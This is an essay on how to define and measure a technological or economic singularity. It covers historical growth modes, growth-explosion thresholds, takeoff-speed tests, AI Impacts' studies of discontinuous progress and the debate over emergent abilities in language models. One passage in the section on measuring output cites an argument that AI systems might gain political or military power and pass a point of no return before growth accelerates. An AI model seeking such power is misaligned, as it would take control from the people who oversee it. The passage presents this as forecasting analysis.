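Unlike intelligence and complexity, world output, the market value of all goods and services produced in a year, has a unit and a long historical record. According to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Economists can use this rate as a baseline and define a discontinuity as growth far above it, though they disagree about how far above it growth has to be and how suddenly it has to start.

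Measuring output also avoids having to measure intelligence. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that smarter people or machines matter because they get more done. Their effect should therefore appear in the growth of the world economy, whether the new intelligence is human, artificial or a mixture. Local improvements too small to affect the world total don't count.

### Hunting, farming and industry

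Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described economic history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate. He had 54 estimates of world output between two million BC and AD 2000. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived the early ones from population figures, since consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Three modes fit the series well:

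| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times | More than 9.2 |

The "mode" before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson included it for comparison and conceded that it isn't obviously growth in output.

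Hanson combined an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* using the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two add up. If *a* is large, the total is close to whichever mode is larger, so the economy switches abruptly when the new one overtakes the old. If *a* is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology then improved farming.

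The doubling time of 6.3 years looks odd because the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson argued that the change to industry was only half complete and that the actual doubling time was still about 15 years. His fit put the midpoint of the change in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the rates for farming and industry, so that output doubles in about 12.5 years. But according to Open Philanthropy, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Part of the gap may come from how new goods are counted in Hanson's data, but the acceleration in his preferred fit has not happened on schedule.

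A new mode of growth can continue for a long time before it noticeably affects the growth of the whole economy. Suppose a sector makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest doubles every 20 years. The whole economy grows by 3.6 percent in the first year instead of 3.5, by 6 percent in the sixth year, and by 30 percent in the tenth. Most people would call this a break, even though the growth rates of the sector and the rest of the economy stay constant throughout.

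Hanson looked for such a sector before the Industrial Revolution and found a candidate in science. From about 1750, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. The match with the economy's later doubling time is only weak evidence, as he said, but it suggests where to look for the next mode. In the 1990s, computer hardware performance was already doubling every one to two years.

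If the next speed-up is as large as one of the three in the table, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calculated that, unless it hit some limit, such an economy would grow by a larger factor in the six years after the change became noticeable than in the previous two million years.

### How much two or three transitions can show

The estimate of about two weeks is much less precise than it looks. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years only a few months before the first version of the paper. The paper also fits a sum of four exponentials, which adds a growth mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. In this second fit, two of the speed-ups are only about fifteenfold and fourfold, and the next doubling time could be anything from two and a half weeks to four years. The two fits are almost equally good,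 with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that past transitions had made growth 60 to 250 times faster, and that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter times follow only from the earlier fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, a growth rate the world hasn't reached.

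The Foresight Institute essay uses the same two speed-ups but estimates one year. Its author objected that a series of equally large speed-ups would lead to infinite output at a finite date, because each mode ends so much sooner than the last. He or she therefore assumed that the speed-ups shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15. The historical data don't rule this out. Estimates based on the same few transitions thus range from a week to four years, a factor of about 200.

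The oldest data are also very sparse. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two population estimates, for two million BC and around 750,000 BC. He cites genetic research that "cannot reject exponential growth" over this period, but two or three data points are hardly enough to test whether growth was exponential. If the hunting mode wasn't a period of steady growth, the Industrial Revolution is the only well-documented transition left.

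Hanson tested the method by fitting the curves to the data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. World output in his series rose 37-fold over that century. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise, while the fit he preferred predicted only 22-fold because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition 40 years too late. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. His dates for the next transition support this, since it should have come in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as farming or hunting did.

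Someone might also doubt that there were separate modes at all. The post by Open Philanthropy describes gradual acceleration, in which the economy grew faster on average as it became larger. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was a steep part of a curve that had been steepening for thousands of years. Hanson found that the best hyperbola, which has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004, fits much worse than a sum of four exponentials. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so we should expect the sum to fit better.

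In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restated the forecast as a testable claim that, within a century or so, growth will take no more than five years to change to a new mode in which the economy doubles every month or faster. One reader complained that everyone would have forgotten the forecast by the time it came true. Hanson also welcomed new archaeological evidence that farming villages had deep roots, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. He took this to show that the change to farming was about as smooth as the change to industry, whereas it had been much sharper in the 1998 fit. A smoother change to farming seems a weaker precedent for a sudden break.

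Hanson's confidence has also varied. In the version revised in May 2000, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of another version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. The weaker wording is probably right, because three eras are some evidence that growth rates can jump but give very little basis for predicting a particular doubling time.

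### Two types of growth explosion

A second way to define the break is to describe the shape of growth after it. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two shapes:

- In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment.
- In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

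They think Kurzweil expects Type I and Vinge Type II, although Vinge had said that he didn't mean infinity.

Type I follows from fairly simple assumptions if machines can do every task. Output is then *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and other capital and *A* is how much each unit produces. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate *sY*/*K*, which equals *sA*. With *A* improving at a steady rate *g*, output grows at the rate

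*g* + *sA*

The second term grows exponentially, so the growth rate never stops rising, but it may rise slowly. If *g* is 2 percent and *sA* starts at 3 percent, growth is 5 percent at first, 8 percent after 35 years, and 30 percent after about 112 years. Most people living through such an explosion would notice only that each generation got richer faster than the one before.

Type II needs machines that also do research. More capital then produces more ideas, and more ideas produce more capital, which leads to the blow-up equation with an exponent above 1. Aghion and his colleagues show that it doesn't even require full automation. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do, β their share of research tasks, σ the strength with which ideas raise output, and φ the strength with which existing ideas help in finding new ones. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

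[σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)] > 1

With α, β and φ all equal to one half, the left-hand side is 2σ, so σ only has to exceed one half.

This result assumes that an abundance of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another. If tasks are more like links in a chain, the weakest ones limit the total. For example, if output is the harmonic mean of productivity across all tasks, and machines make half of the tasks infinitely productive while the rest stay as they were, output only doubles and then stops growing. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. More recently, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones repeated the point about weak links but still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will end 150 years in which US growth has stayed near 2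 percent.

The two types leave out some changes that might be called discontinuities. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists them alongside less extreme outcomes, including a fall in the growth rate and a permanent rise to a higher one, as in the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's next mode would be a permanent rise. An economy that doubled every two weeks forever would therefore fit neither type, but one whose growth rate rose from 5 to 8 percent over 35 years might be in Type I. No finite record can confirm either type, because both depend on what growth does in the limit.

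### Thresholds of 20 and 30 percent

A fixed growth rate is easier to check. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of world output by more than 30 percent a year. This is ten times the rate since 1900 and would double output every two to three years. The exact threshold is a matter of choice, but Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas gives some theoretical reason to ask whether growth could accelerate sharply. That loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. AI that can replace workers might restore the loop, since owners can reinvest output in more machines.

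The economist William Nordhaus set the threshold at 20 percent growth a year. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) models firms that produce with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which gets better and cheaper every year. Growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another as their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, information capital takes over an ever larger share of production, and growth rises without bound. Labour remains a bottleneck if it is below 1, and growth slows to the pace of the labour supply. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth in Nordhaus's simulation exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, although workers' share of income shrinks to almost nothing.

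Nordhaus then asked what an economy on this path should look like early on, and examined US data for six signs:

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but about 100 years from the singularity |
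| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from computers appearing as productivity growth in other industries | Negative up to 2014 |

He concluded that the singularity isn't near. The dates in the table come from extending past trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of all income. Capital's share in the United States had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, which would bring it to 80 percent around 2100. But this projection assumes a constant rate of increase, while the singularity is defined by acceleration. If the hypothesis is right, the share should rise faster later on and reach 80 percent before 2100.

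In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson noted that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. These negative results may mean that the singularity is far away, as Nordhaus thought, or that his model poorly describes how one would begin. For instance, a growth mode that starts in a tiny sector would leave all six signs unchanged until shortly before the singularity.

Recovery from a catastrophe could also meet a threshold for growth alone. If a catastrophe cut world output by 30 percent and the economy recovered within a year, growth in that year would be 43 percent. A careful definition would count only growth beyond the previous peak.

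### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano, who had defended the historical case for faster-than-exponential growth in reply to Felten, proposed a test of suddenness in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). By this test, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. A slow takeoff gives people some years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

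Suppose that the test series measures world output. Its growth rate jumps from 3.5 to 100 percent a year in year 100. The first four-year doubling has to include some of the fast growth. If it ends *u* years after year 100, it contains 4 − *u* years at one-twentieth of a doubling a year and *u* years at one doubling a year:

(4 − *u*)/20 + *u* = 1

This gives *u* = 0.84, so the four-year doubling runs from year 96.84 to year 100.84. It ends during the first one-year doubling, which runs from year 100 to year 101. The takeoff is therefore slow if "before" means before the one-year doubling ends, and fast if it means before the one-year doubling begins.

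The test is useful only if "before" means that the four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling begins. In an economy that never shrinks, output that has doubled in the past year has at least doubled in the past four, so a four-year doubling is always complete by the time the first one-year doubling ends. If "before" referred to the end of the one-year doubling, almost every takeoff would therefore count as slow. Under the first reading, the takeoff in the test series is fast. Annual statistics alone would not show this timing, because both doublings would first appear in the figures for year 101.

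On the stricter reading, the hyperbola 5,000/(50 − *t*) has a slow takeoff, even though it reaches infinity in year 50. It doubles between years 42 and 46, before its first one-year doubling starts in year 48. Hanson's new mode would have a fast takeoff, because with his formula and values the four-year doubling ends some months after the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano's test detects whether there is warning before growth becomes very fast, and has little to do with how far growth eventually goes.

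The other definitions disagree about the test series as well:

| Definition | Verdict on the test series |
|---|---|
| Growth above 20 percent a year | Yes, from year 100 to year 105 |
| Growth above 30 percent a year | Yes, from year 100 to year 105 |
| No complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins | Yes |
| New mode that doubles every month or faster | No: it doubles once a year |
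| Speed-up of at least 60 times | No: the speed-up is 20 times |
| Type I explosion | No: the growth rate jumps once, then falls to zero |
| Type II explosion | No |

The two percentage thresholds give the same result only because the table uses annual growth. Growth averages 26 percent a year over the 15 years after year 100, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one. Over 20 years it averages 19 percent, which is below both. Neither threshold has an agreed averaging period, so forecasters should choose one before they bet on "explosive growth."

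### Growth in 2026

The closest current version of Nordhaus's tests is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve US indicators that its researchers update every month. They kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. They dropped two others because timely data are hard to get, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way it should move. Nordhaus's own model supports dropping the ratio. Once machines dominate production in the model, growth is a constant plus *sY*/*K*, so it can rise only if output rises relative to capital. The falling ratio that he counted as evidence against the singularity might therefore have been slight evidence for it.

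The lab added output growth, interest rates, energy use and several other series. Interest rates are included because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so lenders can charge more. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate how far the series would vary by chance if it stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95 percent as strong evidence.

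On July 1, 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral indicators included growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain). The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Interest rates were still neutral in an earlier version, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published under the name Takeoff Tracker.

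Six of the twelve results are positive, compared with the two or three that chance alone would produce. But the two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, score highly because the baseline is their 2010 level. Both continued an old upward trend, so they would show no break against that trend extended forward, which is the usual baseline for a discontinuity.

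Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, was more optimistic about productivity in February. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He thought companies were starting to benefit from years of investment in AI, but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. As of July, the lab's tracker showed no break in labour productivity.

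Even 2.7 percent is far below the thresholds of Nordhaus and Davidson. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would grow by 2.7 percent in about five weeks. The singularity that Musk, Altman and the Collisons announced had not appeared in US growth figures by July 2026.

### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Long historical comparisons depend on adding up goods that didn't exist at the same time. No Roman could buy an antibiotic at any price, so there is no obvious way to say how many times richer a country with antibiotics is. In Hanson's data, output rises 37-fold in the twentieth century, while growth of 3 percent a year would give only 19-fold, and an adjustment for new goods probably explains most of the difference. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a version of De Long's series without that adjustment. The problem is worse for earlier periods, where the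 output figures are largely population figures converted into another unit, so comparing the farming and industrial modes partly means comparing population growth with growth in goods.

Some economists believe that statistics miss much of what computers do even now. Nordhaus quoted Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that productivity in Silicon Valley was exploding but nobody could measure it properly. Nordhaus agreed that official figures understate progress in some products, such as mobile phones. But if computers and software were improving much faster than the figures show, the industries that use them should appear to get more output from the same inputs, and he found no general pattern of this kind.

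Measurement errors could hardly conceal an explosion in economic growth. If true growth were 30 percent a year and the official figure were 3 percent, official statistics would understate the level of output by a factor of more than three after only five years. Errors can easily hide an acceleration from 2 to 3 percent, however, and they make it hard to compare modern growth with that of ancient farmers.

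A more serious objection is that output may accelerate too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who want to influence the outcome should care about the point of no return, after which they can no longer do so. AI systems might bring the world to that point before output accelerates, for example by gaining political or military power. A company might also use its best systems for research instead of selling them, so they would add little to output while they improved.

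One reply is Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff. Before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money. Many companies will be looking for profitable uses for it, so economic growth should speed up before the more capable AI arrives. This is plausible if progress is gradual and companies are free to deploy what they build, but less so if regulation, secrecy or slow-moving customers keep capable systems out of most industries.

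The events of 2026 show that the delay can be considerable. OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics papers by its unreleased model only three months after the Stanford tracker found that US output was growing at about its historical average rate. This doesn't prove Kokotajlo right about the point of no return, because those systems had not taken control of anything, and mathematics is a tiny part of the economy. But it does mean that ordinary growth figures can't rule out a large jump in what machines can do. Decades later, historians could still use output to decide whether the economy had entered a new era.

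## Discontinuity as a jump ahead of an earlier trend

Growth figures may respond late to a new technology, but people can also measure the technology itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for sudden leaps in the records of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies. It wanted to learn how common such leaps are, as a starting point for judging whether AI will make one. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier the progress came than it would have on the old trend.

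### Converting a surprise into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The researchers start with a metric, such as the pounds of cotton that one worker can clean of seeds in a day, because "the cotton gin" alone gives them nothing to plot. They list the best value known at each date. For each new record they decide whether the trend so far looks like a straight line or an exponential, and they calculate its average rate. For a straight line, the size of the jump is then

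(new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the past rate of progress was 2 units a year, and a new invention reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researchers compare growth factors instead. If the quantity had been growing by a third of a percent a year, the rise from 600 to 800 would equal about 86 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

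The formula subtracts the elapsed time, so progress that only catches up with the earlier trend does not count as a jump. For example, if a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in a day, the jump is zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large, so the one in the example is slightly too small to count as large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the new value clearly departs from a well-established trend. When the earlier records are few or erratic, many different lines fit them, so a new record far from one of those lines isn't very surprising. Two researchers could disagree about robustness, so this part of the definition isn't fully operational.

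The method also needs at least two earlier records to establish a trend, and it excludes the first appearance of anything. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. When the factory made the first one, the number in the world went from zero to one, which was infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate, as it is for the first unit of any product.

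### Ten large jumps

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends (the project's main page counts 38). Ten events had caused large, robust jumps in at least one metric:

| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | About 9,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
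| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
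| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five more events caused moderate robust jumps, and another 48 caused jumps that Grace didn't consider robust. About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust jump, and such jumps made up 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. Grace expected further work to change the list by up to three entries, but not the broad findings.

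The researchers had asked the public for examples of abrupt progress, offered a reward for them, and searched for images of graphs with sudden steps. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure of a third as a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that jump.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by starting from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. Out of 50 technologies, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 19, or 24 percent of the full list, seemed big. Sempere then guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 technologies, or 8 percent of the list.

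Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the measurement is worse, because Sempere mostly read each technology's encyclopedia entry and used personal judgement instead of calculating years of progress. The factor of a third is also only an assumption. Still, the two projects together suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, with perhaps one technology in ten going through one at some point in its history.

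### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The Great Eastern, a passenger ship by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so its paper *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern with the largest Royal Navy warships. The ship was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

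But the warships hadn't been growing exponentially. A plot of 1 divided by the cube of their tonnage is roughly a straight line, like the plot of 1/*N* for world population, and it reaches zero in about 1869. Compared with this hyperbola, the Great Eastern was only 11 years early in tonnage and 13 in weight. The tonnage formula predicts ships of any size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it.

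The Great Eastern was four centuries ahead of one trend curve but barely a moderate discontinuity on another. The data before 1858 favour the second curve, but what happened after 1869 counts against it, because the very large ships it predicted never appeared. No other ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899 or its internal volume until 1901.

### A jump or a new rate of progress

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For the first, which physicists found in 1911, that temperature was 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the next 75 years they raised the record to just under 30 kelvin, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much higher. Then in 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, and a year later a related material reached 93.

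AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58-kelvin gain in 1987 equalled about 141 years of progress and put the record 140 years ahead of the trend. But at the rate from 1986 onwards, 5.7 kelvin a year, the same gain equals about ten years of progress, and the jump is nine years, too small to count as even moderate. Whether 1987 was a large jump or an early point on a steeper trend depends on when one decides the old trend ended.

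AI Impacts starts a new trend at the third point, so its researchers keep the old rate after one surprise and accept the new one after two in a row. The rule doesn't settle every case. Before the pyramids, people had taken seven thousand years to raise the record height from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, the pyramid at Meidum broke that record about forty years later, and within about a century of Djoser's pyramid the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. Under the rule, Meidum still counts as a jump of about 1,000 years, but Grace judged that this jump wasn't robust because it was unclear how the trend should continue after the first pyramid.

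Grace noticed that 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Jumps might therefore be a warning of faster progress. Some of the overlap probably follows from arithmetic, though, because a rise in the growth rate between two records shows up as a jump at the second.

### How often one looks

The size of that effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a quantity used to double every *T* years and now doubles every *S* years, and that someone records it at intervals of *d* years. At the old rate, the progress in one interval would have taken *d* × *T*/*S* years, so the jump is

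*d* × (*T*/*S* − 1)

Longer intervals contain larger jumps. In year 100 of the test series, the doubling time falls from 20 years to 1 year, so each interval of *d* years during the fast growth contains a jump of 19*d* years. The results below all use the old trend as the baseline.

| Records after year 100 | Size of each jump | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | About 1.6 years | Not a discontinuity |
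| Every year | 19 years | Moderate |
| Year 105 only | 95 years | Moderate, just short of large |

With yearly records, AI Impacts' own rule would give a discontinuity of 19 years in year 101 and one of about 16 years in year 102. It would then switch to the new trend and give no more discontinuities. With monthly records, it would never give one. The index is the same in all three cases.

Book production in Western Europe shows the same effect in real data. AI Impacts' figures, which are fifty or a hundred years apart, contain four jumps of more than a century ahead of the earlier trend. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. That change alone gives a jump of 142 years when records are a century apart, but only 1.4 years when they are yearly. Grace sensibly declined to call the press a robust discontinuity and thought it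 more clearly sped up growth.

One remedy is to fix the window as well as the threshold, for example by adding up the years gained on the old trend within any twelve months. In the test series, the twelve monthly gains of 1.58 years add up to 19 years, so monthly and yearly records give the same total. The choice of twelve months is arbitrary, but everyone who adopts it will get the same answer.

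If a jump shrinks towards zero as records become more frequent, it was fast growth rather than a discontinuity. The jump in explosives doesn't shrink. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. One of the first nuclear bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and nobody had built anything in between, so even daily records would show nearly the whole jump.

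For some metrics, the size of a jump depends on how long after the event the measurement is taken. In 1957 a rocket experiment shot metal pellets away from the Earth, and they kept going. AI Impacts counts this as a 35-year jump in altitude, based on where the pellets were after one day. Grace admits in a note that the choice of one day was somewhat arbitrary.

### The right thing to measure

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, which had previously spent over a week on a ship. But Grace calculated that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message and found a jump of 2,085 years, but it might have found no progress at all if it had measured long letters. It also found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in how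 much information a cable or signal could carry and how far.

A small change in how a record is defined can greatly change the size of the jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time. The height of the tallest standing structure had fallen and risen again as medieval spires collapsed and people built new ones, so its recent trend was much steeper.

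The same journeys can also give discontinuities of different sizes, depending on how progress is measured. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an earlier study by Sempere, examined how long it took to travel around the world. The flight that set the record in 1931 was 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 40.5 years ahead if it is measured as the percentage of time saved. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead on the first measure and 27.5 years ahead on the second. The percentage is the more sensible choice here, because a trend in days saved eventually predicts negative travel times.

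Grace found that jumps are more common in some kinds of metrics than others. Counting both robust and non-robust jumps, features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other metrics averaged 0.7. A ship's owner cares less about its size than about what it costs to carry a ton of cargo, and a builder can always make one feature extreme by sacrificing everything else. For example, the Germans sacrificed accuracy and payload to build the Paris Gun, which fired 25 miles into the air and shelled Paris from 75 miles away.

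A metric can also jump because improvements don't affect it until they pass a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, in 1919, planes were around four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped even though planes had improved gradually over sixteen years. Anyone plotting the speed and range of planes could have predicted the jump.

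### Sudden abilities in language models

Thresholds of this kind were central to a dispute about AI that began in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On graphs of test scores against model size, performance on tasks such as arithmetic stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

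In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*⁵.

| Chance that each token is right | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
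|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.2% | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 77% |

If *p* rises steadily as models grow, the score for whole answers barely rises at first and then climbs steeply. The weakest model in the table would probably score exactly zero on a test with only a hundred questions, which would look like a complete lack of ability. The climb looked even steeper because there were few models to compare. Much of the evidence came from the GPT-3 family, but outside researchers had access to only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

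Schaeffer and colleagues rescored these models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting how many tokens were wrong, and the leap became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but set many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring cut-off.

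The paper didn't claim that language models can never make real leaps, and it acknowledged that the best metric depends on what people care about. Someone who asks for the sum of two numbers has no use for an answer with four correct digits out of five. The all-or-nothing score is right for that user, and its steep climb matters even though it was predictable.

Later experiments found abrupt changes that better scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of twelve tests, including school mathematics problems and a large multiple-choice exam, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Below that level, their scores improved steadily. Du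 and colleagues rescored two exams using the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, a continuous measure, and found the same threshold. Mathematically, this is closer to a corner than a jump, because the scores rise gradually from the threshold.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains how a real leap and a smooth trend can coexist. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting values and tested whether they could add longer numbers than any in their training. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with few in between, because some models had learned a general method and others had not. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, but the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trains just one model of each size, as most studies do,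 sees a sudden leap at whatever size the first success happens to occur. The gradual account has a limit, because no model below a certain size succeeded.

The same thing happens during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten versions of each of five small models, which ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For thousands of training steps, a version would fail to continue a repeated sequence, and then it would quickly master the task. The timing of this jump varied randomly between versions, but it came earlier on average in larger models. The jump coincided with the model learning attention patterns that determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it gained most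 of the new ability.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. Both sides of the original dispute were therefore partly right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under other metrics, data subsets and question wordings, and if someone can identify the mechanism inside the model.

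Zhao and colleagues could show that the odds changed smoothly because they could train a model hundreds of times from random starting values. Forecasting a singularity is harder because history happens only once. Even if the chance of some breakthrough rises gradually from year to year, people living through it will see it as absent one year and present the next.

### What ships and pyramids lack

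By AI Impacts' test, the Great Eastern was a larger discontinuity than the Paris Gun and a smaller one than the telegraph. But the ship never filled its holds and failed commercially, and nobody thinks its launch in 1858 made human affairs unrecognisable. The printing press fails the test, though it has a much better claim to have changed human affairs.

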